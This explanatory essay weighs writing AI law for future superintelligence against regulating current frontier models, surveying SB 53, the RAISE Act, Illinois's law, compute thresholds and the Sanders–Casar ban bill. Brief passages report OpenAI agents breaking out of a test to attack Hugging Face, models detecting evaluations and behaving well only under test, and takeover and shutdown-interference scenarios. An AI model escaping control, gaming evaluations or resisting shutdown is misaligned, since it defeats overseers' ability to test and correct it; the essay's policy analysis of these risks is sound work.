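# Writing AI law for future systems or setting precedents with present ones

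## The problem of timing in AI law

Governments that want to regulate artificial intelligence can legislate now for systems that do not yet exist, or they can regulate the systems companies run today and let those rules set precedents for later ones. The choice matters most to people who expect transformative AI, which would bring about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, because a mistake either way could then be hard to undo.

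In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to permanently ban artificial superintelligence. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill's definition covers a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. As far as anyone outside the laboratories knows, no such system exists. The bill is therefore an advance rule, a legal rule that comes before the systems it is meant to govern.

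A year earlier California had enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which applies to companies already in business. The act's text in the AGORA archive of AI legislation, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that develop frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) to publish and follow a safety plan. The plan must describe how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it protects its models from theft and how it manages the risks of using them internally.

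The two texts partly overlap. The ban bill would also pause present work on advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules. California's SB 53 requires companies to plan for "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property, through a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or other crime, or a model's escape from its developer's control. The legislature said advanced systems "could" do these things. A statute for present companies can therefore also address later systems, and the literature review *Advanced AI Governance* places work on "existing and future AI systems" in one field for much the same reason. The main duty in SB 53 is still triggered by a company that already exists, whereas the ban bill's is triggered by a system that has not yet been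 built.

### Why the timing is difficult

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known statement of the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to control while it is young, but nobody yet knows its effects well enough to say how it should be controlled. By the time the effects are clear, industries, jobs and daily habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. His example was the car. In the early twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

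This is the Collingridge dilemma, and it is a matter of degree. Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923, regulators began to phase it down in the 1970s, and a ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996. Late control was possible, but it came after decades of exposure. Ignorance was only part of the problem, since public-health researchers had warned about lead in the 1920s. Collingridge advised people who must decide without knowing the effects to prefer decisions they can later reverse.

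The two American texts respond to different halves of the dilemma. A ban on superintelligence would take effect while the technology is still easy to stop, but its drafters have to describe superintelligence without having seen it. SB 53 is largely a way to gather information. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. That information is most useful if legislators can still act on it when it arrives.

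A related difficulty is that law changes more slowly than technology, which is known as the pacing problem. Congress passed the main American communications statute in 1934 and did not overhaul it until 1996, after cable television, satellites, mobile phones and the commercial internet had arrived. AI law moves faster than that, but still not quickly. New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. According to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the act that December and a negotiated amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, about a year and a half after the legislature passed it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the Utah state representative Doug Fiefia said "Three years is a lifetime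 in AI" at a Washington panel in December 2026, objecting to a federal proposal that would displace state rules for that long.

People draw opposite conclusions from the slowness of legislatures. Some may want to begin early, so that a law is ready when future AI systems arrive. Others may want to keep technical detail out of statutes altogether, because legislators won't get round to correcting it.

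Which of them is right depends partly on path dependence, the tendency of an early choice to make later departures from it harder. Britain's railway gauge is an example. In 1845 a royal commission compared George Stephenson's gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, which he had taken over from colliery wagonways, with the Great Western Railway's gauge of roughly seven feet. The wider track did better in speed trials, but the commissioners recommended the narrower one because the country already had far more of it. Parliament wrote that choice into law in 1846, and the Great Western converted its last broad-gauge lines in 1892. Laws can become hard to change in a similar way, as companies hire staff to comply with a rule and agencies set up offices to administer it. Path dependence therefore makes the timing of AI law matter more, but it favours early action only if the early rule is a good one, and caution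 if the rule is likely to be bad.

### What "precedent" means here

Talk of setting precedents with present systems runs together several things that work differently.

The narrowest kind of precedent is a court decision, which binds lower courts in the same jurisdiction and may persuade other courts. AI-specific statutes have so far produced few such decisions. For example, Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024, and Elon Musk's company xAI and the federal Justice Department both sued over it. The state replaced the Act with a lighter one in May 2026 before any court had ruled, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

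A statute can also set a precedent by serving as a template, meaning that other legislatures copy its definitions, duties or structure. They are not required to copy it, but may do so for convenience or because companies ask for uniform rules. New York's final text "tracks closely" with parts of California's, according to Andrews in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, and Illinois followed both states.

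In the loosest sense, a precedent is an institution or a habit of regulation that outlasts the reasons for it. The RAISE Act creates an office inside New York's Department of Financial Services, and large AI developers will pay its running costs in proportionate shares. California and Illinois instead send incident reports to their emergency-management agencies. Whichever body receives the reports will acquire staff, routines and a view of what AI risk looks like, and a later legislature will probably turn to it first. Publishing safety plans is also a habit of this kind, though it began outside government. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted such plans voluntarily, and it then made them compulsory.

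The strength of an argument from precedent depends partly on the kind of precedent. A court ruling directly constrains later courts, while a template is not binding but can influence law in places where its drafters have no authority. An agency may keep its methods even after a legislature rewrites the statute it works under.

### Compute thresholds

Most of the laws in this debate must specify which models they cover, and they usually do so with a compute threshold, a legal cutoff based on the amount of computation used in training. Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. The count is the total over all of training, not a measure of the computer's speed.

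The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or ten million billion billion operations, though the developer may try to show otherwise. The American state laws use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times as high.

For the language models now in general use, engineers estimate the computation in a training run with a short formula:

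C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training data. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how each parameter should change. For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the European threshold and below the American one. To reach 10^26 at the same size, the developer would need about 42 trillion tokens. SB 53 also counts the compute used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a model can cross the threshold after its first training run ends.

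Legislators like training compute as a measure because a developer can work out in advance whether a law will apply. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to review its definitions every year and to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Training compute does well on the first two criteria but less well on verification, since outsiders rarely see a company's training records. It also measures what went into a model, which is only a proxy for what the model can do, so it could become outdated as training methods change.

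### The laws as they stand

As of early December 2026, the United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. The leading House bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would require audits and risk assessments and let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. The original version would also have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. When federal law displaces state law in this way, it is called preemption.

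That part of the bill has changed since the autumn. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text has not yet appeared. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take control in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues noted in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not signed on to the changes. Bills that the outgoing Congress does not pass will lapse, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and of the superintelligence ban would each have to reintroduce their bills.

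The states have gone further. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's law takes effect a year later, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law and the first to require independent safety audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains. Its duties take effect in stages, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and a late draft of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

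| Law | What it covers | Main duty | Date of effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI systems, by the risk of their use; general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | For models above the line: evaluate and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | In stages; general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, high-risk uses later | Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; fuller duties above $500 million revenue | Publish and follow a safety plan; report incidents within 15 days | 1 January 2026 | AGORA; DLA Piper |
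| New York RAISE Act | Same two lines as California | Publish and follow a safety plan; report incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | New York State Senate |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same two lines as California | Publish and follow a safety plan; undergo a yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027; safety plan and audit from 1 January 2028 | Davis Wright Tremaine; Illinois General Assembly |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Developers training models above 10^26 FLOP | Audits and risk assessments | Not law; under revision | Broadband Breakfast; WLRN |
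| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (federal bill) | Artificial superintelligence; advanced AI during a pause | Do not develop or deploy it | Not law | Los Angeles Times |

California's is the only one of the three state laws in force, and its record is short. The state's Office of Emergency Services must produce yearly summaries of incidents starting in January 2027. New York's equivalent starts in 2028, and Illinois's would start in January 2029 under the current draft. There is therefore very little evidence from the statutes themselves about whether such laws work or what can be learned from them.

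### Four positions

*Advanced AI Governance* traces disagreements over AI policy to differing views on how the technology will develop and how soon, who will build and deploy it, and when governments can act effectively. The views on timing fall into four positions.

Advocates of advance rules would legislate now for future systems, because a prohibition or licensing scheme is of little use unless it is in place before the first dangerous system appears. Advocates of starting with today's systems would put duties on present companies and base later rules on what regulators learn from enforcing those duties. Those who prefer general law would rely on existing rules, such as liability and consumer protection, and add AI-specific ones only where evidence of harm shows a gap. Advocates of government capacity would first fund the expert staff, testing and access to information that officials need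 to write a sound rule or notice that an old one has failed.

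## The case for writing rules before the systems exist

Advocates of advance rules start from harms that nobody could undo. Courts can make a company compensate people for a faulty product, but they could not make up for a permanent loss of human control over AI. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that such a loss could come soon. Paul Christiano helped invent a standard method of training chatbots, sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and used to head safety at the US government's main AI agency. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and he thinks a swarm of AI agents could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. Other researchers put the odds far lower, but the argument still holds at those odds if the risk is too large to wait for a first case.

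The case for legislating early depends on speed as well as irreversible harm, because Congress could wait if dangerous systems gave ten years' warning. *Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, describes a study by the evaluation group METR, which found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Even New York's RAISE Act, which mostly requires companies to publish and follow plans, will have taken about a year and a half to come into force, and a rule that depends on a new agency would probably take longer.

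The same post gives reasons for doubt. Anthropic redacted much of the public report, and some readers think the company's progress comes from spending on computing power, which is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi gives superintelligence a substantial chance of arriving in 2027, though that isn't his baseline. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or has no fallback in case progress takes longer. A statute written now would have to avoid both problems.

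The remaining premise is political, and it follows from the Collingridge dilemma. Once a product is on sale, its makers, their investors and the businesses that rely on it have reasons to fight a ban. This premise is weaker than the other two because opposition has begun before the product exists. AI companies have already put tens of millions of dollars into the 2026 midterm elections, according to Common Dreams, and much of what investors pay for is the prospect of systems that nobody has built yet. Support for a rule can also grow after a product appears. A bill to strengthen American drug law had stalled in Congress, but it passed within months after the public learned in 1962 that thalidomide caused birth defects. AI companies are not uniformly opposed either. According to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed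 a letter asking the government to help develop ways to slow automated AI research, and OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported it.

### How much precaution

People who accept all of this can still disagree about how cautious the law should be. The hard version of the precautionary principle forbids an activity until its proponents show that it is safe. The Wingspread Statement, issued in 1998 by a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists, put the burden of proof on proponents. A public call to prohibit superintelligence, signed by the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, would likewise keep the ban until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Senator Bernie Sanders quoted that call in the findings of an earlier bill, the *AI Data Center Moratorium*.

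Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, made the standard objection to the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Precautions also carry risks, so a principle that forbids every risky course forbids the precautions too. For example, stopping advanced AI might prevent an engineered pandemic but might also delay drugs to treat one.

A softer version weighs the costs. The Rio Declaration of 1992 rejected scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible environmental damage. One can write the idea as a simple test, under which a rule is worth adopting if

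p × r × L > C

where p is the probability of the catastrophe without the rule, r is the share of that probability the rule would remove, L is the loss and C is the cost of the rule. If the catastrophe has a 1% chance and the rule would remove a tenth of it, the rule is worth adopting as long as it costs less than a thousandth of the loss. The hard version amounts to treating L as infinite, so that any chance at all justifies any cost. In the softer version C matters, which is why Fist and Khan look for "low-regret" measures that would do little damage if the danger turned out to be overblown.

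David Guston's *Understanding 'Anticipatory Governance'* (2014) describes anticipatory governance as a capacity spread through society to manage new technologies while people still can. It relies on exploring several possible futures, involving the public early and bringing social scientists into the laboratories. It does not require a prohibition or a correct forecast. Lawmakers can combine it with either kind of precaution, as Sanders and Casar do when they pair a ban with a department that would monitor new systems.

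### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar's bill is 19 pages long, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi*. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the bill would permanently ban anyone from developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing artificial superintelligence.

Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause on other advanced AI would cover systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. This matches the European compute threshold, so the pause would reach some models that the American state laws leave out.

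The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. It would have no fixed end date, so if Congress were slow to fund the department, the pause would last longer. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gives some idea of how long this can take. Congress created the bureau in July 2010 and it opened a year later, but the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013.

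After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit a plan before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department could order companies to modify dangerous systems, disconnect them from the internet or disable them, and it would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A board of AI experts would advise it.

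People who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. For companies, the sponsors propose a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution and loss of the company's charter. The government could also seize intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation.

Since an American ban would not bind anyone abroad, the bill would make it national policy to prevent superintelligence everywhere, through international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. The new department would work with the State Department on the agreements. The bill would start the American pause before any such agreement is in place, though Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory pause without one.

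### How the definition changed

The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence between publishing a summary of the bill on 3 September and introducing the bill on 23 September. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar first applied the term to systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The later press release, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprinted, uses "exceeds" and "most domains" instead. According to Stan, the bill refers to most domains or tasks.

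GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on the day of the first summary, illustrates what the change could mean. There is no agreed list of cognitive domains on which to score it, but suppose a regulator chose 20 and found that Astra did better than people in nine, equally well in four and worse in seven. The table applies both definitions to this hypothetical result, as well as the stricter definition from the Future of Life Institute's petition, quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*.

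| Definition | Comparison with people | Breadth | Result for the hypothetical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of 3 September | Matches or exceeds | A broad range of domains or tasks | 13 of 20 count: probably banned |
| Bill of 23 September | Exceeds | Most domains | 9 of 20 count: not banned |
| Future of Life Institute petition | Significantly outperforms all humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Not banned |

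On these numbers, the change of wording decides whether distributing a model already on sale is a crime. Neither wording settles the bigger question of which humans the regulator would use for comparison. Compared with an average adult, Astra might do better in most written tasks and fall under even the September 23 wording. It would be much further from the threshold if compared with the best specialist in each field.

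The first summary also covered any system that someone could "easily" modify to reach the human level, but the later release leaves that phrase out. The omission matters because developers can make a model considerably more capable after the main training run, through further training or by connecting it to other software.

Both versions have a second criterion, based on power over people rather than test performance. The summary covers systems able to disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". The release adds destroying humanity and drops "undermining", a word that might have covered an effective propaganda tool.

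The bill could still apply to today's models despite its narrower main definition, because it also restricts what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans or modify the system's own functions, and TRT Haber adds the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research. Roll Call describes a ban on systems with these traits, whereas Stan calls self-modification a warning sign to watch for.

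If the traits do trigger a ban, Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) raises a serious objection. It argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits the bill would prohibit. The sponsors' press release does say that AI models can hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research to build smarter AI. The sponsors can reply that this makes the bill urgent, but then it is partly a rule for present systems, and its supporters can't also claim that it would leave existing users no worse off. Caleb Max, head of an industry group called the National Artificial Intelligence Association, told TRT Haber that some executives might say they had already crossed the line, which would make the bill a ban on AI in practice.

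### Other advance rules

An off-switch requirement is less drastic than a ban. The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for AI Action Plan* would have the government require one in every advanced AI system. The switch would automatically halt a system that behaved dangerously, and only a person could restart it. The AI Kill Switch Act, another recent proposal, is named for the same idea. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers, before training a large model, to be able to shut it down completely. An off-switch rule needs no definition of superintelligence, but it assumes that developers can find every copy of a model and that the model will not interfere with the switch. Christiano warns that shutting down a swarm of hostile agents would be harder than it sounds.

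National bans don't apply abroad, so some proposals call for a treaty. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and have governments track AI chips. The ban starts at a tenth of the threshold for Sanders and Casar's pause, so it too would stop work that companies now do routinely. The threshold is low to leave a margin for error, because the drafters expect more efficient training methods to produce more capable models with the same amount of computation.

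Governments have banned a technology by treaty before anyone relied on it. In 1995 they agreed a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, which no army had yet used widely. A similar treaty on AI would be harder to reach. A weapon's design is good evidence of its purpose, and blinding lasers had a narrow military use and few commercial backers, whereas companies want more capable AI for almost everything.

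Some advance rules concern legal status rather than safety. A 2022 Idaho law denies legal personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment. A 2024 Utah law bars government bodies from granting or recognising personhood for AI, animals, plants, land and bodies of water. Those lists suggest that the drafters had campaigns for the rights of rivers and lakes in mind at least as much as AI.

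These statutes are easy to apply, since nobody has to measure what a system can do. They may still fail to achieve their purpose. Shawn Bayern argued in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015) that existing American company law would let someone set up a limited liability company and leave software in effective control of it. The software would not need to be a legal person, because the company would be one. The statutes also deny personhood in advance to any future system that might deserve some legal protection, though a state legislature can repeal an ordinary statute.

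Another approach is to pass a ban now that binds only future models. A 2023 open letter, also quoted in Sanders's data-centre bill, asked laboratories to pause training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's best model. The pause would not have taken away any product people already used. Such a ban addresses the political premise because it takes effect before the new models have customers. However, companies with strong models would keep them while newcomers could not catch up, and the law would need a way to measure "more powerful". Developers could also keep improving the exempt models unless the law treated a large enough improvement as a new model.

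### Can drafters foresee the technology?

The main objection to all these rules is that lawmakers cannot know what they are regulating. People who study AI have published predictions that others can now check, and the accuracy of those predictions partly tests this objection.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 participants, some of them experts on AI and other global risks and the rest superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compares their forecasts with outcomes. The percentages below are the probabilities each group gave to the AI results that occurred by mid-2025.

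| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts and people with the best general forecasting records both expected slower AI progress than occurred, though the experts' forecasts were more accurate. Lawmakers who had relied on either group in 2022 would have thought they had more time than they did.

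*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, by contrast overestimated the pace of progress. It predicted that AI agents would solve 85% of the software problems in a test called SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best published score that summer was about 75%. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on quantitative measures had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, a milestone two years away in the scenario would take about three. Since then, opinion has shifted back towards expecting faster progress. The same group revised its timelines after the METR study in November 2026, and thezvi welcomed the revisions but complained that many forecasters should have made them months earlier.

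So careful people have misjudged the timing by enough to matter, in both directions. These errors do the most damage to rules that depend on a forecast, such as a pause that must begin at 10^25 FLOP. If progress is slower than expected, the pause holds back harmless work, and if training becomes more efficient, dangerous systems can stay below the threshold. A ban on superintelligence is less sensitive to these errors. Passing it five years early would do little harm if it applied only to superintelligence, but passing it a month late could defeat its purpose.

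The record also covers only test scores, but drafters need to know which harms AI will cause and through whom. No comparable record exists for forecasts of an AI takeover, because no takeover has happened.

### Rules keyed to an outcome

Defenders of advance rules also argue that a rule can forbid an outcome without predicting the design that would produce it. TRT Haber reports that the advocacy group ControlAI praised Sanders and Casar's bill for using a definition based on the capacity to overpower the federal government, because legislators would not have to specify in advance how such a system would work. A ban on systems that can disempower humanity would apply to any such system, whether it was a language model or a kind of AI that nobody has thought of yet.

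This is a good answer to the charge that the statute will become obsolete, but it leaves enforcers with a hard measurement problem. They can't let a system try to overthrow a government to find out whether it could, so they would have to look at component abilities. Christiano's list of the advantages AI might have over people includes hacking, persuasion, control of drones and robots, and the invention of weapons. An inspector could test some of these separately, but would still have to judge how they combine. How dangerous a system is would also depend on things outside the model. A thousand copies with internet access may be able to do what one isolated copy can't, and better computer security could make the same model less dangerous from one year to the next.

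A recent incident suggests that the line would be blurry in practice. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Christiano thinks the episode went nearly the way a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over. Even with a full account of the attack, an official would still have to decide whether the agents were "able" to disempower anyone or only to get into some servers.

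The vagueness matters more because the bill carries criminal penalties. American courts can strike down a criminal law that gives people no fair notice of what it forbids, as the Supreme Court did with part of a federal sentencing statute in *Johnson v. United States* (2015), and Max expects the bill's penalties to be challenged on those grounds. The recklessness standard also makes a developer who tests thoroughly and finds warning signs easier to convict than one who never looked, because recklessness in American law usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. The bill partly corrects for this by having the department review plans before development and monitor systems throughout their lives. The officials doing those reviews would decide what the law forbids in practice, because they would have to turn "disempowerment of humanity" into tests that a company could pass or fail.

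## The case for starting with today's systems

No existing system has the power to disempower humanity, so nobody can practise testing for it. Advocates of starting with today's systems want regulators to learn from the models companies already sell. They want developers to test models before release, publish the results, report accidents and let outside auditors check their work. These duties address harms that people suffer now, such as fraud and biased hiring. They also give a government staff, records and legal powers that it could later apply to stronger systems. On this view, a legislature should draft even a modest rule with its later influence in mind.

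### The same duties for present and future harms

Three American law professors, Arbel, Tokson and Lin, have made the legal argument at length. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, they object to the public dispute between people who worry about discrimination, privacy and fraud and people who worry about catastrophe. Both sides tend to assume that attention to one kind of harm takes attention from the other. In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Tokson, Arbel and Lin, 2024), they reply that both kinds of harm call for much the same oversight.

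Bias and unintended goals can both arise in an AI system long before anyone uses it. Amazon built a model to review job applications, and it marked women down because it had learned from the company's past hiring. A system could also acquire a goal in training that its makers did not intend. A regulator who looks only at how people use finished products would be too late in both cases. Tokson and colleagues therefore want oversight of design, training, deployment and any fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) after release. Their longer article also calls for oversight of testing and of the choice of a system's objectives.

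One example is an early accident at OpenAI. A coding error reversed the sign of a language model's reward during training, so the model learned to produce whatever human raters liked least. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. The error did no lasting damage, but Arbel and colleagues would treat it as a major accident because some training errors might be impossible to fix afterwards.

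Red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, is their clearest example of a duty that helps with both present and future systems. It shows whether a chatbot will produce abusive text, but also how a model acts in unfamiliar situations, how easily someone can manipulate it and how much dangerous information it holds. Government screening before release could likewise catch a discriminatory model now and a dangerous one later. Rules on who owns and controls an AI company help make it obey the law and can also restrain a race to release unsafe models. The three authors also include liability. If companies have to pay for crashes by driverless cars, developers get used to testing their systems in new surroundings.

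Liability carries over to future systems less well than the other duties, because damages come too late when a harm is irreversible. Arbel and colleagues accept that lawsuits and penalties are not enough. They expect courts to be short of resources and AI harms to be hard to trace to a culprit, so they favour requiring companies to get a licence before developing a new system or using one in a new setting. They also consider self-improving AI a good candidate for prohibition. Their programme is much more demanding than California's SB 53, which requires no licence, and it partly overlaps with the case for advance rules. Supporters of disclosure laws can borrow their reasoning about first steps, though Arbel and colleagues would want to start with more than disclosure.

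Advocates of starting with today's systems also expect later laws to be easier to pass, since lawmakers could amend an existing statute instead of writing a new one. That is plausible, because the definitions and the agency would already be in place. But an amendment still needs a majority, and lawmakers who return to a law can weaken it, as Colorado's did when they replaced their broad AI Act with a lighter one.

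### Early choices and the internet

After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Governor Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to study how California should govern advanced AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) presented the group's conclusions the following June. It endorsed no bill, but SB 53, which became law three months later, addresses many of the same subjects, including published safety practices, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

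Bommasani and colleagues argue that lawmakers need not wait until they can observe a harm. They point out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do extensive damage. They would also accept, as evidence, historical comparisons, simulations and adversarial tests (deliberate attempts to make a system fail). One of their main examples is the oil industry, where researchers at ExxonMobil modelled future global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83% while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain. Independent checks on the industry's research could have given governments that evidence much earlier.

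AI forecasters are in a weaker position than ExxonMobil's scientists were, because climate models rest on well-understood physics and no comparable theory predicts what the next AI model will be able to do. Adversarial tests can understate the danger if a model behaves well only during them, and Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that models can often detect when someone is evaluating them.

Their argument that early choices constrain later ones for a long time rests on the history of the internet. Its designers built the first protocols, the shared rules by which computers exchange data, for a small community of users who trusted one another. Experts already knew of the danger. A 1976 article documented 339 computer-related crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a program that copied itself from machine to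 machine. He wanted to count the computers on the network, but he could not stop the program, and it compromised 5–10% of all connected machines within a day.

Morris became the first person convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, but the weaknesses he had exposed remained as the network came into commercial use. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that it was too late to secure its foundations. They estimate consumers' losses at 0.9% to 4.1% of GDP a year, but do not estimate how much a safer design would have prevented.

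The Morris worm example is good evidence that technical designs persist, but weaker evidence that statutes do. A protocol is hard to replace because computers can exchange data only if they follow the same one, so anyone who switches alone loses contact with everyone else. Engineers published a replacement for the internet's addressing system in the 1990s, and networks were still moving to it 25 years later. A legislature can amend a law by majority vote, and everyone in its territory must then follow the new text, so no one has to switch alone. Laws may persist for other reasons that the Morris worm example doesn't show.

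Congress has amended the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law that Morris broke, several times, yet it has never defined access "without authorization", a phrase central to the offence. According to Bommasani and colleagues, California has amended its data breach law several times to cover more kinds of information as new threats appeared. In both cases lawmakers kept the basic structure and changed the coverage. These are only two statutes, but they suggest that later lawmakers may find it easier to add to a list than to rethink the law, so drafters should take most care over who owes a duty and what triggers it.

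Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that AI developers can test in isolation and keep more control over release than the internet's designers had. That control ends once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, since nobody can recall all the copies. An early rule on publishing weights could therefore have lasting effects even if the rule were easy to repeal.

### Agreeing on a rule but not on the reason

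A coalition for present rules has to unite people with very different worries. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, suggested that its members borrow the "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which parties support the same policy without reconciling their reasons for it. For example, the drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights agreed on a list of rights without agreeing on where rights come from.

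Stix and Maas set two conditions. The parties must have little hope of resolving their underlying disagreement soon, and they must share an urgent practical problem. Stix and Maas think AI policy meets both, partly because interests and public perceptions will harden and make later reform more difficult.

They propose four areas for cooperation: norms for publishing AI research, military uses of AI, disinformation, and tools that companies or governments could use to steer what people think. Both groups can support restricting those tools, one to protect privacy and democratic accountability now, and the other to prevent a future regime from using them to lock in its values indefinitely. Rules that both groups accept may also stay useful for longer, because they can't depend on AI advancing quickly or standing still.

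Stix and Maas themselves point out several weaknesses. The agreement may break when the technology changes, because the parties never worked out its limits. Suppose both groups support incident reporting, and a legislature then proposes to extend it to faults that developers find in-house. People who wanted to protect consumers may see no reason to support the extension, while people who fear a loss of control may consider such faults the main thing to report. An early deal can also cut short a discussion that would have led both groups to a better policy.

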